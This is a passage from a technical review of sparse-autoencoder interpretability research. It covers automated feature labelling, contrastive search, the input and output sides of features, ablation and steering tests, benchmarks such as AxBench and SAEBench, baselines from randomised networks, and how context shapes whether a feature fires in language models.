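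A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases in *DECODE* by having three models label each feature and comparing the results. Experts then check selected features and decide whether the labels missed a pattern in the wording (such as a shared suffix) or in the context (such as a topic or tone), or whether the examples have nothing in common. Agreement between the models helps the experts decide where to look, but the models may share biases.

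### Labels tested by an agent

In the basic procedure, the labelling model writes one description and gets no feedback on its accuracy. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, November 2025) turns labelling into a series of experiments. It uses GPT-5 to propose four hypotheses from the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs the sentence through the model under study and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, which can have several parts if the feature is polysemantic.

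A labelling model that only reads examples of strong activation cannot discover which similar sentences fail to activate a feature. SAGE checks this by testing such sentences. One feature of Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". SAGE also found that sentences about ordinary door locks did not activate a Gemma feature related to locks in computer code.

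Han and colleagues compared SAGE with single-pass labels, also written by GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy, the share of newly written sentences that activated the feature to at least half of its maximum in the original examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.30 with single-pass labels and 0.59 with SAGE. The simulation score rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy favours SAGE somewhat, because SAGE also refines its labels by writing sentences to activate the feature. The improvement in simulation is therefore more conservative evidence. The 120 features tested are also a small sample for models with hundreds of thousands.

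*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a later agent, DAFI, and tests labels both on texts that should activate the feature and on similar texts that should not. On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%, though DAFI also uses this measure as feedback while refining its labels. Both agents needed close to 0.8 million tokens per feature. At that rate, a dictionary with a million features would take almost 800 billion tokens, so for now such agents are better suited to features that a researcher already has a reason to study.

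### From a concept to a feature

Researchers often start with a concept and want to know which features respond to it. They can search the labels, but a label may be wrong or use different words. Contrastive search works without labels. The researcher collects one set of texts that contain the concept (A) and another that don't (B), and ranks the features by

score = average activation in A − average activation in B

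*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) uses this difference to find features for a topic, setting negative values to zero.

Features with large activations can dominate this ranking. Suppose a punctuation feature averages 6 in texts about coffee and 5 in other texts, while a coffee feature averages 0.6 and 0.05. The punctuation feature ranks higher because its difference is 1 and the coffee feature's is 0.55. Yet the punctuation feature's averages may differ only because the texts about coffee have shorter sentences. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a variant from 2025 that divides the size of the difference by the sum of the feature's variances in the two sets of texts. If the variances are 4 and 4 for the punctuation feature and 0.5 and 0.05 for the coffee feature, their scores become 0.125 and 1, and the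 coffee feature ranks higher. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) selects candidate "reasoning" features with a related measure, the difference in averages expressed in standard deviations.

Contrastive search finds anything that differs between the two sets, so the second set must be chosen as carefully as the first. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, noticed that small chat models use a narrow range of words to answer questions such as "what fascinates you?" Qwen3-1.7B's answers, for example, often mentioned the mind and philosophy. They sorted about 4,000 generated answers into three groups: 1,633 introspective answers with these words, 367 introspective answers without them, and 1,994 answers to practical questions, such as how to change a tyre. They scored each feature by how much more it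 activated, on average, in the first group than in the other two. Comparing the first two groups helps separate the vocabulary from the type of question, since both groups answer introspective questions.

With 32,000 features, some will differ between any two groups of answers by chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. They also resampled the answers 500 times to see which features stayed in the top 50.

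The researchers still had to label the features they found, and one label described when its feature fired but did not fully predict what the feature would do. Judging by the contexts where it was most active, the feature fired when the model pointed out that it was an AI. But when the researchers amplified it, the model did not simply add more of these disclaimers. At one setting, it took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of the answers were fully coherent.

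### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

A feature has an input side, the texts that make it fire, and an output side, the words that become more likely when it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on texts about business and financial competition but promotes words related to war. These fit together because the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Its label would be "business competition" if based only on the input and "war" if based only on the output.

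The simplest way to read the output side uses the last step of the language model, in which it compares the final residual vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the feature's decoder direction d with the same vectors. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for token t is

output score of t = d · u_t

where u_t is the vocabulary vector for that token. The highest scores show which tokens the feature promotes directly, and a language model can turn this list into a label. The method needs no example texts, but it ignores any effects that pass through later layers. A second method includes these effects. The researchers amplify the feature while the model reads 32 random excerpts and record which tokens' scores change most.

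Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature labels from four models against both inputs and outputs. Labels based on activating texts better predicted what activates a feature, while labels based on outputs better identified text generated with the feature amplified. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that used both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. Labels based on activating texts alone are therefore a poor guide for using a feature to change a model's behaviour.

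Some features are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that leads the model to produce words about reputation, but the label describing its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. The feature fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, so a label covering all those places would have to summarise much of how the model makes predictions.

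In September 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how often a feature's input and output sides differ. Their agent wrote an input label, an output label and an explanation of how the two are connected for each of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both labels passed the team's tests for 215 features, which the researchers then sorted with the help of a language model.

| Relation between input and output | Share of the 215 features | Example |
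|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | construction materials → "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected meanings | 63.7% | tourism → "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No supported connection | 7.0% | "progress" → "whilst", "enquiry" |

Of the well-described features, 70.7% had an output meaning that differed from the input meaning or had no supported link to it. This doesn't mean that as many ordinary labels are wrong, because deciding whether two meanings are the same or only connected is a matter of judgement. Some features with different but connected meanings stay close to their topic, such as one that fires on the king of Swaziland and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". The more worrying cases, in which the output can't be guessed from the input label, make up 7% of the sample. The figures also come from a single model and dictionary, and leave out the 35 features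 that the agent could not describe well on both sides.

One would expect a feature's input and output to differ in a network that predicts the next word. A feature that only repeated the topic it had detected would contribute little to choosing that word. The tourism feature contributes more because it helps the model move from a general topic to particular places.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

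Both sides of a feature also leave traces in the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, first posted in January 2026, describe a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder weights read from the residual stream, and the decoder direction writes to it. Alongside the output score above, they calculate

input score of t = e · s_t

where e is the vector of encoder weights and s_t is the vector with which token t enters the model. A high score means that the token itself tends to switch the feature on. They also pass the decoder direction through the query and key weights of the next attention layer, to see whether the feature changes what a token looks for in the text or how much attention it receives from later tokens. None of this requires example texts or a labelling model.

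Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a token-level meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features met these criteria on the output side, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none met them on the output side in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. The input side showed the opposite trend, so early features seem to detect tokens and late ones to predict them. The exact shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng based on the median values in one layer, but the output-side trend across layers hardly changed when they used others.

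They then checked these predictions by setting features to zero (ablation) in the Gemma 2 9B and Llama models. Removing a feature that had passed the test changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed it, in 88% to 100% of pairs depending on the layer and model.

The other three quarters of the Gemma features may still be meaningful. A feature for a topic, a tone or a grammatical role might promote many different words and so fail a test based on ten similar tokens. Other features may mainly direct attention. Liu and Deng identified some whose weights suggested a specialised role in the next attention layer, and removing these almost always disturbed attention more than removing comparable features did. Lists of activating texts or promoted words may not reveal much about such features. Liu and Deng's method covers only the direct path to the output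 and the next layer's attention, so it can miss features that act through an MLP or through layers beyond the next.

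## How can one test that a feature means what its label says?

If a feature means "coffee", it should fire on all text about coffee and on no other text. Removing it should weaken the model's use of the concept, and amplifying it should make the model mention coffee. These tests become more demanding in roughly that order. Researchers also need to run the same test on something that should fail it, such as an untrained model, to know how much evidence a pass provides.

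### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature is specific if it fires only on its concept, and sensitive if it fires on every instance of that concept. Suppose researchers test a feature labelled "coffee" on 10,000 texts, of which 100 are about coffee. A perfectly specific and sensitive feature would fire on those 100 texts and no others.

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Text about coffee | 40 | 60 |
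| Other text | 2 | 9,898 |

Precision, the share of firings that fit the label, measures specificity. Recall, the share of coffee texts on which the feature fires, measures sensitivity.

precision = 40 / (40 + 2) = 95%

recall = 40 / (40 + 60) = 40%

When this feature fires, the text is almost certainly about coffee. But the feature misses most coffee texts, so its not firing is only weak evidence that a text is about something else. It may represent something narrower, such as espresso.

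This problem barely affects the usual label scores. In a detection test, the label would correctly classify 40 of the 42 active texts and 9,898 of the 9,958 inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 97%. The 60 inactive texts it gets wrong are so rare that a random sample of 50 inactive texts would usually contain none of them.

To find such gaps, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on newly generated texts that resemble those known to activate it. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Spot checks suggested that the new texts did resemble the old ones, so the low sensitivity was probably due to the features themselves.

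Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how common the concept is. If only one text in 10,000 were about coffee, the same feature, with the same error rates, would have a precision of about 17%. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, correct for this when they match features to tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

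F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The coffee feature would get 0.56. They then recalculate the score as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand, so that rare and common tags are comparable. Tags are imperfect, however. A post about doctoral applications may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe", and a Europe feature that fires on it will seem to be wrong.

A test of precision, like a label score, should include texts that almost fit the label as well as unrelated ones. In 2026 researchers challenged supposed reasoning features by looking for texts that activated them without containing any reasoning. But even a feature with perfect precision and recall might only accompany the concept, without the model using it. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to change it and observe the effect.

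### Removing and amplifying a feature

Let h be the residual vector for a token, d the feature's decoder direction and f its activation. Researchers can clamp the feature to a chosen value α, or add a fixed amount of its direction:

clamping: h_new = h + (α − f) d

adding: h_new = h + α d

Ablation is clamping with α = 0. If the coffee feature has strength 1 on a token, ablation subtracts d, clamping to 8 adds 7d, and adding 8d brings the strength to 9. On a token where the feature has strength 0, clamping to 8 and adding 8d have the same effect. The later layers then process the changed vector as usual. For steering, researchers normally repeat the change on every token while the model generates text.

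Templeton and colleagues made steering famous in May 2024 with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Texts and pictures of the bridge also activated the feature, so the evidence from both inputs and outputs supported the label.

Ablation tests whether the feature matters at its normal strength. It is also a stricter test than steering of whether one feature holds the whole concept. Suppose five features each carry a fifth of the model's information about coffee. Amplifying one may be enough to make the model talk about coffee, but ablating it leaves four-fifths of the information in place. For this reason, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) chose ablation over steering for two of their measures in *SAEBench*.

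An ablation that has no effect doesn't refute the label, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, discusses networks in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If researchers remove one pathway, another takes over, and the removed pathway looks irrelevant although the network normally uses it.

A changed output doesn't confirm the label by itself either, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Steering with it at low and medium strengths had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated the word "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". Someone who only counted words about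 education would conclude that the feature controls the topic of schools.

Steering with one feature also changes the readings of others, because their directions overlap. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, adding 8 units of coffee lowers the reading for Korean text by 4, so either change could explain a difference in the output. A successful steering test shows that the feature affects the output as its label predicts, but not that it fires on coffee or that the model relies on it at normal strengths. A convincing experiment compares the effect with that of steering other features at the same strength, and has a judge rate whether the text is still fluent as well as whether the concept appears.

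### Features against prompts and finetuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared labelled features with other methods on a large scale. It took 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, and tested whether the features and the other methods could detect and produce the labelled concepts.

The detection test used responses that a language model wrote with each concept (positive examples) and without it (negative examples). Some negative examples used an ambiguous word in a sense that didn't match the concept. The score is the probability that a method rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. SAE features averaged 0.695, and difference-in-means averaged 0.942. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that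 of the positive ones and uses the result as the concept's direction.

Most of this gap came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the 144 training examples for each concept to pick the feature that detected it best, the average rose to 0.917. So the dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the label pointed to a different feature. However, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, at 0.914.

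For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting, which means instructing the model to include the concept, averaged 0.894. Full finetuning, which retrains all the model's weights, averaged 0.676, though the team ran it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts per layer. Difference-in-means averaged 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Choosing the features with the training examples had helped a lot in detection but did not help here (0.157).

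Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly promote certain words. To tell them apart, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction should promote most, amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the most likely of these tokens really becomes more likely. With p for that token's probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

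(1 − r/V) × p

The test takes a single pass through the model and no labelled examples. High scores appeared mainly in the model's later layers, in line with Liu and Deng's analysis of the weights. Few features scored high on both input and output. One output feature promoted the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

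The table gives the steering scores for the larger Gemma model. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of finetuning that use fewer computing resources than full finetuning because they train a small number of added parameters.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
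| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the filter, SAE features come close to LoRA, but the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared in the unfiltered replication, perhaps because the team used different instructions or the judge is inconsistent. The filter also removes concepts whose features don't steer well, while the other methods' averages include every concept. The result can help someone find a feature that steers, but it doesn't show that the labels that failed the original test were correct.

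Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia labels with Stack Exchange tags, kept the 50 best matches between tags and features in each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for every feature. For several forums, steering then performed about as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher than before, because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than many automatic labels. On the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as high as prompting.

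Their procedure included a filter based on Arad and colleagues' output score, but leaving it out made little difference, so labels that fit a feature's inputs well also predicted its effect on the output. This seems to conflict with the finding that features rarely score high on both input and output, although the two teams measured the input side differently. The judge may also have been too strict, since Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly contained the concept but got a zero for it. They still describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking labels than for building products.

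Testing a single feature may also be too narrow. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy for any of several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were close to that of a classifier trained on the concept tended to steer about equally well. The dictionary may have split one concept among several features. If so, a weak effect from one of them is little evidence about the concept as a whole.

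### Does better reconstruction mean better features?

These tests all concern individual features, but researchers also want to know which training method produces better dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most new methods had been justified by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. They compared over 200 dictionaries of seven types on eight measures. One measure, RAVEL, tests whether editing features can change one fact without disturbing others. They transfer some feature activations from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and check whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

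Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, but at the usual sparsity levels they did best on five of the eight measures, including RAVEL and a test of how well a single feature can identify a known concept. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had better label scores, but for most dictionary types they were worse at isolating concepts. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction alone would therefore have led to the wrong method and the wrong size for some purposes.

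Researchers have since found problems with two of those five measures, both of which use ablation. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether ablating the features most related to gender removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the features for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others. Both measure the effect on a classifier that the researchers trained, without running the language model.

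*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures. With 500 features ablated, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as the dictionaries were trained longer, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better. Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations made from known directions, and added a perfect dictionary that contained the true directions and activations. With ten features ablated, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal, and targeted probe perturbation scores had essentially no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true directions.

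The other measures were more reliable, but they can rarely distinguish between similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary three times each. On several measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. The most reliable measure tests single features or small groups of them on 113 classification datasets instead of the original five. So part of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries is weak, but the point about reconstruction doesn't depend on it.

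Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that point in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 100-entry vectors, each combining an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

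The concepts in this experiment occur independently of each other, unlike concepts in language, and no one knows whether real activations are sums of this kind. The result for TopK shows that the right training method can sometimes solve the problem. The practical risk for users of existing dictionaries is that rare concepts are missing, even when the reconstruction looks good.

### Baselines that should fail

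Searching a dictionary for a concept means testing many features, and some will look significant by chance. The same problem appears in a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The scanner recorded many places in the salmon's brain, and a standard analysis found some whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 1,600 would pass even if none were related to the concept. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests.

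*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this correction is not enough for neural networks. It gives the example of BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. A simple classifier trained on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict better than chance whether the sentences were positive. Random weights still pass on information about the words in a sentence, so beating chance doesn't show that the model learned the concept. The paper recommends also running the whole analysis on a randomised version of the network and reporting how much stronger the effect is in the trained one. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a partly trained version, depending on what they want to rule out.

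Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of several versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- a model with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either including the vectors with which tokens enter the model or leaving these as they were;
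- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

A language model then labelled 100 features per dictionary, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Reconstruction was also often similar for the trained and randomised versions. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result for a one-layer model.

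In defence of SAEs, the labels for the randomised models may well have been correct. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so a dictionary can find features for single tokens, and a label such as "the word coffee" accurately describes such a feature. When the control gave a token a different vector at every occurrence, the scores collapsed. Fuzzing is also an easy test for such labels because it marks the tokens.

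Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the randomised models they mostly responded to one or a few. The team claims only that a high average label score can't show that SAEs learn something from training, not that they learn nothing from it. For a single feature, the label gives some indication of whether the feature depends on training. A feature labelled "the word coffee" would be unremarkable in a random network, whereas one that responds to the same idea in several languages would be hard to explain without training.

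Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and randomised part of the dictionary. They trained dictionaries with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In the second, the encoder weights were random and stayed fixed. In the third, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions started out random and could move only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point was at least 0.8.

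The soft-frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as the fully trained ones. With an average of 160 active features, a soft-frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one. For BatchTopK dictionaries, the label score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the trained one, and the soft-frozen version matched or beat the trained one on RAVEL. Some of its features had abstract labels, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

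"Random" is a misleading description of this version, however. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a soft-frozen direction turn about 37 degrees from its starting point, which is enough to learn a great deal. It can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

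The fully frozen versions are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse than normally trained dictionaries on some measures. The JumpReLU dictionary explained only 58% of the variance with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, BatchTopK dictionaries with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after normal training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

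On the test of whether a single feature can identify a known concept, the dictionary with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the dictionary with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The first result is unsurprising, because the test uses only the feature activations, which come from the encoder, and in that version the encoder was free to learn. The second is more serious, because random encoder weights make each feature respond to an arbitrary direction, yet the best of 73,728 such features does almost as well as the best trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large some features will match a concept by chance. Anyone who searches a whole dictionary for a coffee feature should therefore compare the best match with the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size, and test it on texts that weren't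 used in the search.

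## Why does a feature fire in one context and stay silent in another?

A feature's activation depends on the whole activation vector at a token, and attention has usually already mixed information from earlier text into that vector. The same word can therefore activate different features in different sentences. Researchers want this for ambiguous words, but it becomes a problem when a feature's label names a word or a topic without giving the conditions under which the feature fires.

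### How context reaches a feature

The residual stream is a running total, so we can split a feature's weighted sum into a part from the word itself and parts that the layers have added. Suppose a feature for river banks fires when its sum exceeds 1, and the word "bank" alone contributes 0.7. If the text has mentioned a river, attention might add 0.9, so the sum is 1.6 and the feature fires. If the text has mentioned a loan instead, attention might subtract 0.4, so the sum is 0.3 and the feature stays silent.

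Word order matters too, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. In a text that begins "The bank of the river", the model processes "bank" without any information from "river". Nothing yet indicates which kind of bank the text is about, so a river bank feature may fire only on later tokens.

### Ambiguous words

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether dictionaries separate the meanings of ambiguous words. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, such as a space in the jungle and a space between someone's teeth. In the other half, the meanings differ, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer space. For each sentence, the team recorded which feature was most active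 on the word. Ideally, that feature is the same in both sentences when the meanings match and different when they don't.

For some words, the top feature fit the meaning in context well. When "space" meant outer space, the top feature promoted tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the one for the gap between the teeth promoted "occupied" and "vacated". Other cases are less convincing. When "ball" meant a dance, the token that the top feature promoted most was "oons", which completes "balloons".

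The overall scores were low. A publicly available dictionary for GPT-2 small classified 66% of the pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, and dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B scored 51% and 52%. With the GPT-2 small dictionary, the same feature came first in 94% of the pairs with matching meanings, but judging by that dictionary's other scores, this also happened in more than 60% of the pairs with different meanings.

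The dictionaries may still separate the meanings despite these scores. The most active feature might represent the word "space" in any sense, while a less active one distinguishes between the senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may have little to do with the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

They also looked at where in GPT-2 small the meanings separate. The share of different-meaning pairs with different top features rose from around the sixth layer. Within the fourth layer, it was much higher for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream, which is plausible because attention brings in the context. But top features picked at random would score almost 100% on this measure, because the two in a pair would hardly ever match. The attention dictionary was also worse at assigning the same feature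 to matching meanings, so some of its higher score may come from inconsistency.

### Three coffee features

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) show how a feature's label can hide the role of context. They studied Llama 3.1 8B using public dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. More than 150 features had labels that mention coffee. They tested three of these features, from layers 17 and 18, on single words and short phrases.

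| Label | On "coffee" alone | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | silent | fires after "cup of" or "drank", even in "drank poison" |
| topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance | fires weakly | also fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| mentions of coffee and related terms | fires | fires on "coffee" whatever the other words are |

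Ronge and colleagues consider the first feature too sensitive to context to be interpretable, at least with its current label. But a better label seems possible, because the feature apparently fires on whatever someone is drinking. People write about cups of coffee far more often than cups of poison, so the labelling model's examples probably contained mostly ordinary drinks, and it labelled the feature for those drinks rather than for the fact that someone was drinking them.

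Other labels make a feature seem more sensitive to context than it is. One feature, labelled as references to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. Another, from layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

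Tests on isolated words can miss such differences. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features, and for each one the researchers chose ten words or short phrases that matched its label. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. The researchers conclude that the labels can't be used to tell the features apart. But the drinks feature may have done badly because its list contained items such as "cold brew" and "Pinot Noir" without the "cup of" or "drank" that the feature needs to fire.

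Steering was also hard to predict. It worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The right strength differed between features. Asked to continue "My favorite sport is", the unmodified model chose baseball. Amplifying a tennis feature at strength 1 made it choose soccer, and it chose tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health led the model to name coffee as its favourite drink at strength 5, but at strengths 6 and 8 it named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Steering could also affect text that the feature's label doesn't cover. Suppressing the "hazards" feature removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings.

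The researchers chose these examples by hand and used a single random seed. They generated only one output per setting, so the switch to soccer could be a chance effect of disturbing the model slightly, unrelated to tennis. The study therefore shows that misleading labels and unreliable steering are easy to find, but not how common they are.

### Adding an adjective

*Beyond a Bag of Features* measures context-dependence more systematically. The researchers built 200 series of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which features were active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the noun to keep its features and gain a few for "yellow". The researchers calculated

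share lost = features active without the adjectives but not with them / features active without the adjectives

The share was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew as the phrase gained adjectives and was often higher in deeper layers. The main experiments used Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was similar in larger Gemma models and in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Next, the researchers checked whether the lost features had been active in earlier layers. They kept the longer phrase and applied the same dictionary to the residual stream at each earlier layer. Roughly 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun. The share was lower for features lost in early and late layers. Many features therefore seem to have affected the computation before the layer the researchers examined. However, a dictionary trained on one layer may give unreliable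 readings on another.

They also found that, at the layer where these previously active features were lost, about 80% of their weighted sums on the noun were near zero. For most of the dictionaries, this means between −θ and θ, where θ is the feature's firing threshold. Only a few sums were clearly negative. The signal behind these features seems more likely to have faded than to have been strongly suppressed by the adjective, since we would expect strong suppression to make many sums negative. Suppose a noun has 100 active features in a middle layer and loses 40 of them. About 24 of the 40 would have been active earlier, and about 19 of those would now have sums near zero. The features that had not been active earlier followed no simple pattern.

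The model may still have information about the shovel even when these features are lost. A feature might represent a noun that directly follows "a", so it should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The measure also counts the loss of a barely active feature the same as the loss of a strongly active one. The lost features had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed, so they may be harder to describe to begin with.

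Sparse autoencoders can keep the same features active when directions are combined, at least on artificial data. The researchers trained some on vectors that were simple sums of known directions, then compared the features active on a combination of two directions with those active on either one alone. Once the dictionary was large enough, the two sets were nearly the same. In a real model, "yellow" is a separate token, and its effect on the vector for "shovel" depends on what attention and the MLPs do with it. Features may therefore not simply add up there, even if the dictionary is accurate.

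### Features for reasoning

Context is especially important for an abstract concept such as reasoning, which no single word identifies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines features that researchers would normally select by contrastive search. The study covers 22 combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. For each combination, the team took the 100 features that best separated worked-out solutions from ordinary web text.

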